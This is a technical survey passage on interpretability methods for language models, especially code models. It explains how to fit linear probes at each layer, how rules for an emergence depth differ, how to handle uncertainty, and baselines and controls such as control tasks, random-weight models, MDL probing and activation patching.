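*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the layers of sixteen models and summarized their similarity as a single number, effective depth. Models with at least 7 billion parameters scored only 1.15 to 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 blocks. A low score does not mean that most layers do nothing, because a model with *L* layers that all write unrelated outputs would score 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is always below 2. The size of the layers' outputs is better evidence that updates are small. *Do Language Models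 Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, these outputs become much smaller relative to the stream near the middle and stay small until the last few layers.

Because each layer adds to a running sum, probes at neighboring layers are not independent measurements. If layer 12 writes a variable's type, the type may stay readable up to layer 20 because it remains in the sum. Raw distances between layers' vectors are also unreliable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that normalization lets a single coordinate grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes. Belrose and colleagues found two such coordinates in Pythia 12B, which appear at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers. Without these coordinates, the hidden states drift apart smoothly from layer to layer.

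High similarity between two programs' vectors can be just as misleading. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found that randomly paired code snippets had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama, depending on the layer. Subtracting the average vector removes most of the direction that the snippets' vectors share.

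### Vectors averaged over a whole text

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared how well each layer's output represents a whole text, using 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A 16% gain is hard to explain as a result of picking the best of many layers, though a small gain could partly come from that.

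Skean and colleagues connect the better performance of intermediate layers with compression in the middle of decoder-only models, where the vectors of a text's tokens concentrate in fewer directions. They attribute the compression to next-token training. An image model trained to predict the next patch did best in its middle layers, while four image models trained in other ways improved up to the last layer. However, intermediate layers also did better in BERT, which showed little compression, so compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

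Diera and colleagues found a similar peak for code. They collected 7,735 solutions to programming problems in 11 languages and averaged the hidden states of each solution. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to predict the problem's tags, which describe its content, and another to predict the programming language.

| Model | Problem tags | Programming language |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | best at relative depth 0.5–0.6, then a gradual decline | near the maximum at almost all layers |
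| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | best at relative depth 0.5–0.6, then a gradual decline | near the maximum at almost all layers |
| StarEncoder | weaker and flatter, with a later peak | near the maximum at almost all layers |

Relative depth is the layer index divided by the number of blocks, so the peak lies at about layers 16 to 19 in CodeLlama and 14 to 17 in Qwen2.5-Coder. StarEncoder is an encoder, unlike the other two.

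These curves are hard to apply to a single token because they come from vectors averaged over a whole program. At layer 0, the average for a Python program already includes the embeddings of `def`, `:` and `return`, which identify the language. The vector for `total` contains only the name at that layer, and a Java program could use the same name. The flat language curve therefore does not show that every token's vector encodes the language from the start. Similarly, a problem tag may become readable in the average because many tokens each contribute a little, or because a few contribute a lot.

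Averaging vectors can also hide differences between languages. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) compared translated sentences in two multilingual models. The averaged vectors were similar for all languages, with cosine similarities close to 0.9 in the middle layers. But the way a sentence's tokens were arranged relative to one another was clearly different for languages with little training data.

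Kargaran and colleagues also used averages in a second experiment, which measured how often a snippet's closest match was its own translation. This score kept rising until just before the last layer, which doesn't fit the idea that shared content is concentrated in the middle. But the translations usually kept the same variable names, which may have made them easier to match. C# matched the other languages best overall. Diera and colleagues argue that such similarity scores also depend on the length of the code. After they subtracted the average vector and compared only snippets of 200 to 800 characters, no language was central in all three models.

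### Why a property can become harder to read

One of several possible explanations for the late decline in the tag curves is that the models delete the information. Lad and colleagues suggest that the score-lowering neurons in the last layers may remove features that are no longer needed.

A property can move to a different direction in later layers. Busigin and Pinter trained probes to predict whether the model would join a split word successfully. After the third block of Llama 2 7B, a direction fitted on isolated words worked almost as well on words in sentences (AUC 0.91) as on isolated words (0.94). In deeper layers, it did much worse on words in sentences than a direction fitted on those words, so the information was still there, but context had changed how the model encoded it.

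Interference can also lower a score. Suppose layer 10 writes +1 along some direction if `total` is an `int` and −1 otherwise, and everything else in the stream adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at 0 is right about 98% of the time. If later layers raise the standard deviation to 2, accuracy falls to about 69%, even though no layer has removed the original signal. Another direction might still separate the two cases, but a probe may need more training data to find it.

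Even if the last layers really delete the type from the vector at `total`, the model may still be able to use it. In those layers, the model only has to predict a line break at `total`, and attention may already have copied the type from a middle layer to later tokens.

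## Fitting a linear probe at every layer

To find the depth at which a property becomes readable, researchers freeze the model's weights, train a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden states, and compare how well the probes do on new programs. They plot the scores against the layer index to get a layer curve, then use a rule to reduce the curve to a single number, the emergence depth. Choices in producing the curve and in choosing the rule can both move the emergence depth by several layers.

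### Labels, tokens and positions

The labels come from ordinary programming tools. A parser gives node types, a type checker gives types, and running the program gives values. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, parsed methods from compilable Java projects to label 20 kinds of AST node. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, generated short Python programs with single-digit answers and ran each one to verify its answer.

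A parser reports positions in the source text, which the researcher has to match with the model's tokens. In line 5 of the example function, `total` occupies columns 11 to 15, counting from 0. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so the token may cover columns 10 to 15. Researchers usually match by overlap, counting every token that shares a character with the name as part of it. Python's *ast* module counts columns in bytes but tokenizers often count characters, so one accented letter earlier in the line can shift a label onto the wrong token. A single token such as `):` can also belong to two constructs, and the researcher has to drop it or choose one of them.

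Each example then needs a readout position. For a name split into several tokens, this is usually the last one. For a property of a whole program, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. The choice of position can matter as much as the choice of layer, as it did in the string-closing circuit.

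### From hidden states to a layer curve

One pass of the model over a program produces the vectors for all layers. Di Cicco's model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 blocks and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so saving every layer for 10,000 tokens would take about 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Some software applies the model's final normalization to the last vector before returning it, so the returned vector differs from $h_t^L$.

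The researcher next divides the data into training, validation and test sets, and all tokens of a program must go into the same set. Otherwise the `total` of line 4 could be a training example and the `total` of line 5 a test example, and the probe could score well by recognizing the program. Splitting by program may not be enough, because two files can begin with the same license text and imports. Under the causal mask, the vectors for that shared opening are identical at every layer, so the test set could contain exact copies of training examples. Splitting by repository and removing duplicates reduces this risk.

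Each coordinate is then standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed separately for each layer from the training set alone. Without this step, a comparison between layers would be unfair. If the hidden states at layer 30 are four times as large as at layer 1, a probe at layer 30 can produce the same scores with weights a quarter of the size, which makes a penalty on squared weights one-sixteenth as large.

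For a yes-or-no property, the probe at layer *l* computes the probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_l \cdot z_i^l + b_l)}}$$

where $z_i^l$ is the standardized vector of example *i*. Training chooses the direction $w_l$ and the constant $b_l$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w_l \rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first term penalizes confident wrong predictions, and the second, the regularization term, penalizes large weights. With more than two classes, a softmax turns the class scores into probabilities.

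A linear probe needs regularization when it has few training examples. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and trained on about 355 at a time, each represented by a vector of 2,560 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, an unpenalized probe could fit almost any labels perfectly. Di Cicco first reduced the vectors to the directions that account for 95% of their variance, then chose among five penalty strengths by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set and scores the probe on it.

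The final step is to score each probe on the test set by accuracy or AUC and compare its score with controls, such as predictions from the token's text alone.

### Rules for naming an emergence depth

An invented model has eight blocks, and a linear probe at each layer predicts some property of `total`. A layer's gain is the change in probe accuracy from the previous layer.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
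|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Gain | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The total gain, from layer 0 to the peak, is 0.34. Five common kinds of rule give four different depths:

| Rule | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above a threshold, here 0.80 | 0.82 > 0.80 | 3 |
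| Half of the total gain | 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.77 | 3 |
| 90% of the total gain | 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.906 | 5 |
| Peak layer | maximum of 0.94 | 6 |
| Gain-weighted mean layer | 1.07 / 0.34 | 3.1 |

A fixed threshold is simple but arbitrary. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines the onset as the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.6, which in this example is layer 0. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) requires test accuracy at or near 100%, which no layer here reaches. Thresholds also fail to distinguish between properties when the task is too easy. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), the probes for all six moral categories passed 0.6 at layer 0, so all six had the same onset.

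Rules based on a share of the gain adjust for the starting accuracy, but they return a depth even if accuracy rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. They make sense only when the gain is clearly larger than the noise. If accuracy has a long plateau, its peak can come many layers after most of the improvement.

Probe scores can also dip partway through the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the score for a reasoning concept in Gemma-2-2B fell below its layer-0 level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. A rule that picks the first layer above a threshold could select a layer before such a dip, even though the property is not readable in the next layers. Requiring two or three consecutive layers above the threshold makes this less likely.

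For each program, Chen and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe predicted the right digit. Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this rule. If a probe guessed randomly among ten digits, independently at each of 28 layers, it would be right at least once for 95% of programs. Requiring three correct layers in a row would reduce that to under 3%, but real probes at neighboring layers make similar guesses, so the requirement helps less than this calculation suggests. Chen and colleagues gave their probes an eleventh class for states from which no digit was readable, and found that their main results held when they required two or three consecutive correct layers.

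### The expected layer and its origin

The gain-weighted mean adapts a method from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They wanted to know where BERT encodes parts of speech, sentence structure and other properties of English text. They decided against a separate classifier for each layer because information about a word can be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard it. Instead, the probe for layer *l* received a weighted mixture of all layers up to that one:

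$$\gamma \sum_{k=0}^{l} m_k h_t^k$$

Training set the scale γ and the weights $m_k$, which are positive and add up to 1, together with the probe. If $S_l$ is the score of the probe for layer *l*, the expected layer is

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,(S_l - S_{l-1})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} (S_l - S_{l-1})}$$

The formula leaves out examples the probe can already predict at layer 0 and gives roughly the average layer at which the remaining examples become predictable.

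Each mixture probe has access to everything the previous one had, so the score rarely falls. When each probe reads only one layer, the score often falls, and these drops distort the average. In the invented example, continuing the sum to layer 8 would lower the result from 3.1 to 2.2, even though a drop in later layers doesn't mean the property became readable earlier. The adapted version therefore stops the sum at the layer with the highest score. Its value can still differ from Tenney's, because a mixture can combine evidence spread across several layers.

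Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Individual sentences could follow another order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the model first treated Toronto as a city, then as an organization after identifying it as the one being "smoked".

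Tenney and colleagues also measured depth using the weights $m_k$ of the full mixture. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1–7, but the weights were concentrated in layers 9–20. They attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues.

The weights are less trustworthy when vectors differ in length. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) showed that XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than its later vectors, so a probe may give them a large weight just to compensate for their length. Hidden states also grow in decoder-only models, so the same objection applies there. Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and averaged the layer indices, weighted by the probes' scores. If the scores are accuracies, this average changes little with the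 shape of the curve. In the invented example it is 4.4, and a flat curve would give 4.

The order in which two properties appear can reverse depending on whether it is judged by where probe accuracy peaks or by where it gains the most. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained small nonlinear probes on BERT models for seven languages. They compared words used as their most frequent part of speech with words used as a rarer one. Accuracy peaked at layer 3.6 on average for the frequent cases and at layer 6.1 for the rarer ones, but the largest single gain came at layer 2.3 for the frequent cases and at layer 1.3 for the rarer ones. The results also varied a lot between models. Accuracy for the frequent cases peaked at layer 2 in the Turkish model and at layer 6 in the German one. An order found in one model with one measure is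 therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

### Probing only what a layer added

To separate a layer's own contribution from what earlier layers wrote, a researcher can train the probe on the update

$$u_t^l = h_t^l - h_t^{l-1} = a_t^l + f_t^l$$

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe at every layer to identify patterns of repeated words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of another, and the probe had to identify which of six rules the prompt followed. The prompts used two vocabularies with no words in common, with 20 prompts per rule in each. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by memorizing words.

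In Qwen3-8B-Base, the rule was most readable from the updates of the middle layers. A second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth. This is good evidence that the middle layers write information about the pattern that does not depend on particular words, though the tests used artificial word sequences rather than code.

A property can be readable from a layer's update even if the layer added no new information about it. Suppose layer 3 writes the type of `total`, layer 4 writes nothing about it, layer 6 writes it again, and layer 9 erases it by writing the opposite vector. A probe could read the type from the updates at layers 3, 6 and 9, although only layer 3 added new information.

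| Measure | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the accumulated vector | high | high | high | chance |
| Probe on the update | high | chance | high | high |
| Gain from adding the update to the previous vector | large | none | little or none | none |

The update of layer 9 depends on the type, so a probe can read the type from it even though the layer removes the type. The measure in the last row avoids this mistake. Kunz and Kuhlmann calculated it by giving a probe the vectors of two neighboring layers side by side and subtracting the score for the earlier layer alone. The later vector is the earlier one plus the update, so this pair contains the same information as the earlier vector and the update.

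### Why a single layer is often unreliable

On a flat curve, a few test examples can change the emergence depth. If the invented accuracies come from 500 test examples, the probe at layer 4 predicted 450 correctly. Three more correct predictions would raise its accuracy to 0.906 and move the 90% depth from layer 5 to layer 4.

A peak in probe performance can mean little, as Di Cicco's results show. The cross-validated AUC was highest at layer 30, but it was between 0.873 and 0.878 at all eight layers tested. Over 50 random splits, the selection procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and each of the other six in at least two. Di Cicco suggests that the slight decline after layer 30 reflects a shift toward predicting the next token, but a difference of 0.005 is too small to support this. Because the experiment covered only layers 29 to 36, it also cannot show where correctness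 first becomes readable; the AUC might have been just as high at layer 15.

Skipping layers causes a similar problem even when the probed layers span the whole depth. If a researcher probed only layers 0, 4 and 8 of the invented model, the accuracies would be 0.60, 0.90 and 0.88. Half the gain, 90% of the gain, the peak and the gain-weighted mean would all fall at layer 4, but only because of the spacing. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes 12 evenly spaced layers per model, which would leave gaps of about six layers in a model with 64 blocks.

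Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates its score. Suppose eight layers all have a true accuracy of 0.90, and the researcher tests each on 500 examples. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the eight would score about 0.92 on average. Since the layers share the same test examples, the bias is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* reports an average bias of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found at most 0.010.

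Selecting the best layer on test data can substantially inflate the peak score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on validation data rather than test data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because the researchers had selected it on the test data.

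The remedy is to choose the layer before looking at the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training data. Di Cicco repeated the whole selection inside each training set and obtained an AUC of 0.881 on the held-out tasks. Choosing the layer this way makes the score trustworthy but doesn't show that layer 30 has a special role.

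### Reporting the uncertainty

The depth at which a property becomes readable needs its own confidence interval, separate from the one for the probe's score, and a researcher can estimate it by bootstrapping. The researcher draws the same number of test programs with replacement, recalculates the score at every layer, applies the rule that picks the depth, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the middle 95% of the resulting depths run from layer 4 to layer 7, the researcher should report that range. Each resample should consist of whole programs or repositories, because tokens from the same file are not independent. To claim that types become readable before runtime values, the researcher should subtract the depth for types from the depth for runtime values in every resample and check whether the difference is consistently positive.

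*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a one-sigma range of layers for each peak. For one of its five properties, the range covers nearly the whole network, so the peak can't be used to place that property at a particular depth.

Resampling the test set does not capture the variation that comes from training the probes. Karmakar and Robbes trained probes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and found that the curve across layers became smoother as the number grew. Bumps in a curve from a small dataset may therefore disappear with more data. The best check is to repeat the experiment with new training sets.

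Random splits of one dataset are a weaker check because they reuse the same examples. Di Cicco's interval of ±0.008 describes the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. The uncertainty about new tasks is larger. For an AUC of 0.88 with 178 passing and 266 failing tasks, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.03, which is several times the differences between the layers.

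## Baselines and controls for probe results

A high probe score doesn't show that the model has computed the property. The embedding of `while` is enough to classify it as a keyword, and a probe can also detect a neighboring token that attention has copied, or memorize which words go with which label. Researchers therefore compare a probe with simpler predictors and with probes trained under conditions where a high score would be little evidence that the model had computed the property.

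### An easy property and a hard one

Suppose a linear probe at layer 10 predicts with 95% accuracy whether a token is an identifier (a name such as `total` or `xs`). The token-identity baseline uses only the token's text and assigns each vocabulary entry its most frequent label in the training data. If this baseline scores 93%, ten layers of computation have added only two percentage points of accuracy.

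Those two points come from a minority of tokens. Suppose that for 80% of tokens, such as `while` or `+`, the token's text always determines the label, and both methods get them right. The other 20% are ambiguous. For example, `match` is a keyword in some lines of Python and a variable in others, and `total` is not an identifier inside a comment. On these tokens, the baseline is right 65% of the time (13 of 20) and the probe 75% (15 of 20), which is a more informative comparison than 93% and 95%.

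Now consider a property that the token's text cannot settle: whether `total` in line 5 is an `int` or a `float`. A researcher could write programs in pairs. One version sets `total = 0` and an unused variable `scale = 0.0`, and the other swaps the two values. The order of the two assignments is random, and the loop adds only integers. Both versions contain the same tokens equally often, and the tokens just before the last `total` are identical. Invented results for the two properties might look like this:

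| Predictor | Identifier or not | `int` or `float` |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent class | 60% | 50% |
| Token's text | 93% | 50% |
| Linear probe at layer 0 | 93% | 50% |
| Text of the token and the two before it | 94% | 50% |
| Linear probe at layer 10 | 95% | 90% |

The layer-0 vector depends only on the token (and in some models its position), so it usually adds little to the token-identity baseline. But it can do better on tokens missing from the probe's training data, because similar words often have similar embeddings. The baseline with neighboring tokens matters because one attention head in the first block can copy the previous token. For the type of `total`, all these baselines are at chance, so the probe's 90% accuracy depends on information that attention brought from the assignments.

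### Baselines in studies of code

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) uses a separate baseline for each of its eight tasks. The baseline for a token's place in the AST is the most frequent answer for that token's text. The baseline for the depth of the whole tree is a regression on the number of tokens, and the one for telling accepted solutions from wrong ones is a classifier based on word counts. The probes beat every baseline, but only narrowly at detecting wrong solutions and predicting how readable people found the code.

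In another task, the probe had to predict whether a variable was declared at the point where the program used it. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, criticize this task because always answering "declared" is 90% accurate. They attribute the problem to a dataset too small to allow a harder, balanced selection. The high baseline makes an accuracy of 94% much less impressive, but it doesn't overturn the result, since Troshin and Chirkova report error rates of 1.4% to 6.1% for PLBART and CodeT5, compared with 10% for the constant answer.

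Karmakar and Robbes gave every class the same number of examples in their own 15 tasks. In one task, the probe sorts keywords, operators and symbols into ten categories, and the test tokens never occur in training. The probe might learn the category of primitive types from `int` and `double` and then have to recognize `float`, which it could not do by memorizing the category of each training token.

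Probe results from BERT, which was trained on English text, also served as a baseline for the code models. In detecting misspelled types such as `flaot`, where chance is 50%, the best code model reached 95.9% and BERT reached 89.9%. Most of the code model's score therefore doesn't depend on training on code, probably because a misspelled word splits into unusual tokens. Training on code made more difference for the keyword categories, where the best code model reached 79.2% and BERT reached 54.0%.

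A layer-0 baseline can change the interpretation of a well-known result. Earlier research found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's hidden states. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model and explained 88% of the variance in both coordinates at layer 24. But at layer 0, the embedding of the name's last token already explained 49% of the variance in latitude and 56% in longitude. The earlier study started at layer 1, so it could not show this. The later layers improved the predictions mostly by placing towns in the right country. For code, a probe could similarly predict `int` from the embedding of `count`, because programmers usually give that name to whole numbers.

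### Models with random weights

A layer can make a property easier to read without having learned anything about it, because even random weights mix information from different tokens. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested this on ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. They kept its trained embeddings and randomized the weights of the layers above.

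When the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, its accuracy was 80.9% at layer 0. It rose to 94.0% after the first trained layer and to 90.3% after the first random layer, so random mixing was enough for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. The second random layer added almost nothing. A jump between layers 0 and 1 is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the property, but later gains are harder to explain by random mixing.

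Transformers with random weights can also produce results that look meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models. Sparse autoencoders rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders' standard quality scores were broadly similar whether the Pythia weights were trained or random.

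One random model may score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes a hypothesis test with many of them. If *B* is the number of random models, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least as high}}{1 + B}$$

With 19 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and it is reached only if the trained model beats all 19. A claim at that level therefore needs at least 19 random models.

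### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another control keeps the trained model but trains the probe on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with small models that track bracket depth. Average accuracy on shuffled labels stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, compared with a baseline of 24.23%, while probes trained on the correct labels reached 100%. A shuffled-label score clearly above the baseline would point to a mistake, such as test examples in the training set.

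Shuffling the labels is too easy a control to pass. It removes the connection between a token and its label, so even a probe that relies only on the token's text will fail on shuffled labels, and its score on the real labels will look meaningful. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that solve physics equations. Every concept passed the shuffling test easily, because shuffling destroyed the smoothness that even random networks produce.

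Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preserved the connection between words and labels. In their control task, each distinct word receives one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. In code, `total` might always belong to class 3 and `xs` to class 1. The only way to predict these labels is to recognize the word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

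$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They used it to evaluate probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what the vectors encode. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at layer 1 but more selective at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read at layer 1. A drop in accuracy at later layers might therefore reflect weaker information about the word, even if the model encodes the property just as well.

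Selectivity scores can be compared only if they come from comparable control tasks. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) gave a random label to each example instead of each word, because their programs already had random names and values. With eight data types, the control score was close to chance (12.5%), so their selectivity is roughly accuracy minus chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned one random label to each position, to test how well a probe could do by recognizing position alone. Position can also be a clue in code, where `return` statements often come at the end of a function.

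Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that seemed selective in other tests still reached 74.48% on a control task. Because the vectors contain word identity, a high control score may reflect the vectors as much as the probe.

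Subtracting a baseline's score also has a weakness. Suppose the token-identity baseline and a layer-10 probe both score 93% but make mistakes on different tokens. The difference is zero, yet together they might reach 97%. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this addition directly by giving the probe the baseline features *B* in both cases:

$$\text{score}([B;\, h_t^l]) - \text{score}([B;\, 0])$$

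In the second term, zeros replace the hidden state. Only information that *B* lacks can raise the result.

### How powerful a probe should be

Voita and Titov avoid choosing a fixed probe size by measuring how much effort it takes to predict the labels. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. In the online version of their method, the sender transmits the first *n* labels without a probe, trains a probe on them, uses it to encode the next block, and then retrains it on everything sent so far. With *K* classes, the total is

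$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{j > n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label of example *j*. Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels, each costing one bit without a probe. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 labels cost 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach the same level, the total is about 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the second property is harder to extract.

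For parts of speech at ELMo's layer 0, a nonlinear probe scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, so selectivity was negative. The code was shorter for the real labels (173,000 bits) than for the control labels (302,000 bits), correctly indicating that the real labels are more regular. Code length also favored layer 1 over layer 2 (96,000 bits compared with 115,000), while selectivity favored layer 2, so the choice of measure can change which layer seems best.

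Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal as estimating the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*, which is how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so they recommend the most accurate one available. But there is a limit to what any probe can find. The model computes its vectors from the text, and by the data-processing inequality, a computation cannot add information about *T* that its input lacked. If *S* is the text and $H^l$ the vectors of all tokens at layer *l*, then

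$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;H^0) \ge I(T;H^1) \ge \dots \ge I(T;H^L)$$

If the vectors still determine the text, all these quantities are equal. A perfect probe with access to every token would then produce a flat layer curve, from which we could learn nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make information easier to extract, but they don't define "ease of extraction". Code length is one way to measure it. Linear probes are also justified for questions about depth because attention heads and neurons begin by applying linear operations to their normalized input, so the next layer can use linearly readable information in a single step.

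### Why readability can still rise with depth

A probe usually reads the vector at a single token, where information can increase across layers even though the information in all the tokens together cannot. In the paired programs with `0` and `0.0`, the text contains one bit of information about whether `total` is an `int` or a `float`. At layer 0, the vector of `total` in line 5 contains none of it. After attention brings information from the earlier assignment, this vector can contain the whole bit.

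Layers can also change the form of information that is already there. For example, only a nonlinear probe can read the exclusive-or of two facts until a feed-forward layer makes it linearly readable. So if a nonlinear probe succeeds several layers before a linear one, a change of form plausibly explains the gap. If both improve at the same layer, new information has more likely arrived from other tokens.

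Troshin and Chirkova found similar results with linear and nonlinear probes on every task except data flow between two tokens, where the nonlinear probe was clearly better. This is probably because a linear probe adds up a separate score for each token's vector, so it cannot check whether the two tokens refer to the same variable.

### Renaming variables and changing only the property

Renaming every `total` to `var1` leaves the program's behavior unchanged. If a probe still works on the renamed code, its score does not depend on the meaning of that name. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because renamed code may be unfamiliar to the model. Training a new probe on renamed programs shows whether the property is still readable in another direction. Gorgone and Carcassi use a harder test, in which names suggest the wrong type.

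Renaming identifiers leaves other surface clues in the code, such as punctuation. When Troshin and Chirkova replaced identifiers with placeholders, most probe scores changed little, except when the task was to guess the variable's name. Hiding punctuation lowered scores more, and brought the code model PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. A probe can therefore succeed without meaningful names and still depend on the surface of the code. That dependence isn't necessarily a misleading shortcut, since brackets and semicolons carry much of a program's structure.

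A stricter test changes the property and keeps almost everything else the same, as in the programs with swapped values. For roles, replacing `x` with `1` in line 4 turns the accumulator into a counter. A probe that relies only on what the two versions share gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

Even then, the probe may be detecting the edited token instead of the property. In the type example, attention could have copied `0.0` to the last `total` without the model representing the type `float`. A researcher can check this by training the probe on programs that start with `0.0` and testing it on programs that produce a `float` by another route, such as `total = 1 / 2`.

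## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even if a linear probe can read the type of `total` from the layer 10 vector in the paired `int` and `float` programs, later layers may not use that information. They may take the type from another token, or an earlier layer may have finished using it. To test whether later layers use it, researchers change the vector during a run and observe the output.

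Changing the vectors can work at a different depth from probing them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe for a vision–language distinction reached its maximum score at every layer of Chameleon-7B, but changing the vectors had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's scores therefore could not have identified that layer.

### Activation patching

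Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two prompts that differ in one key fact. The paired programs are suitable, because they differ only in whether `total` starts at `0` and the unused `scale` at `0.0`, or the other way round. If both end with the comment `# type of f([2, 3]):`, the model should continue with `int` or `float`. The procedure is then:

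1. Run the `int` program and save its hidden states.
2. Run the `float` program, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output scores of `int` and `float`.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Let *D* be the score of `int` minus the score of `float`, before the softmax. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

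$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{float}}}{D_{\text{int}} - D_{\text{float}}}$$

If *D* is 4 in the `int` run, −4 in the `float` run and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

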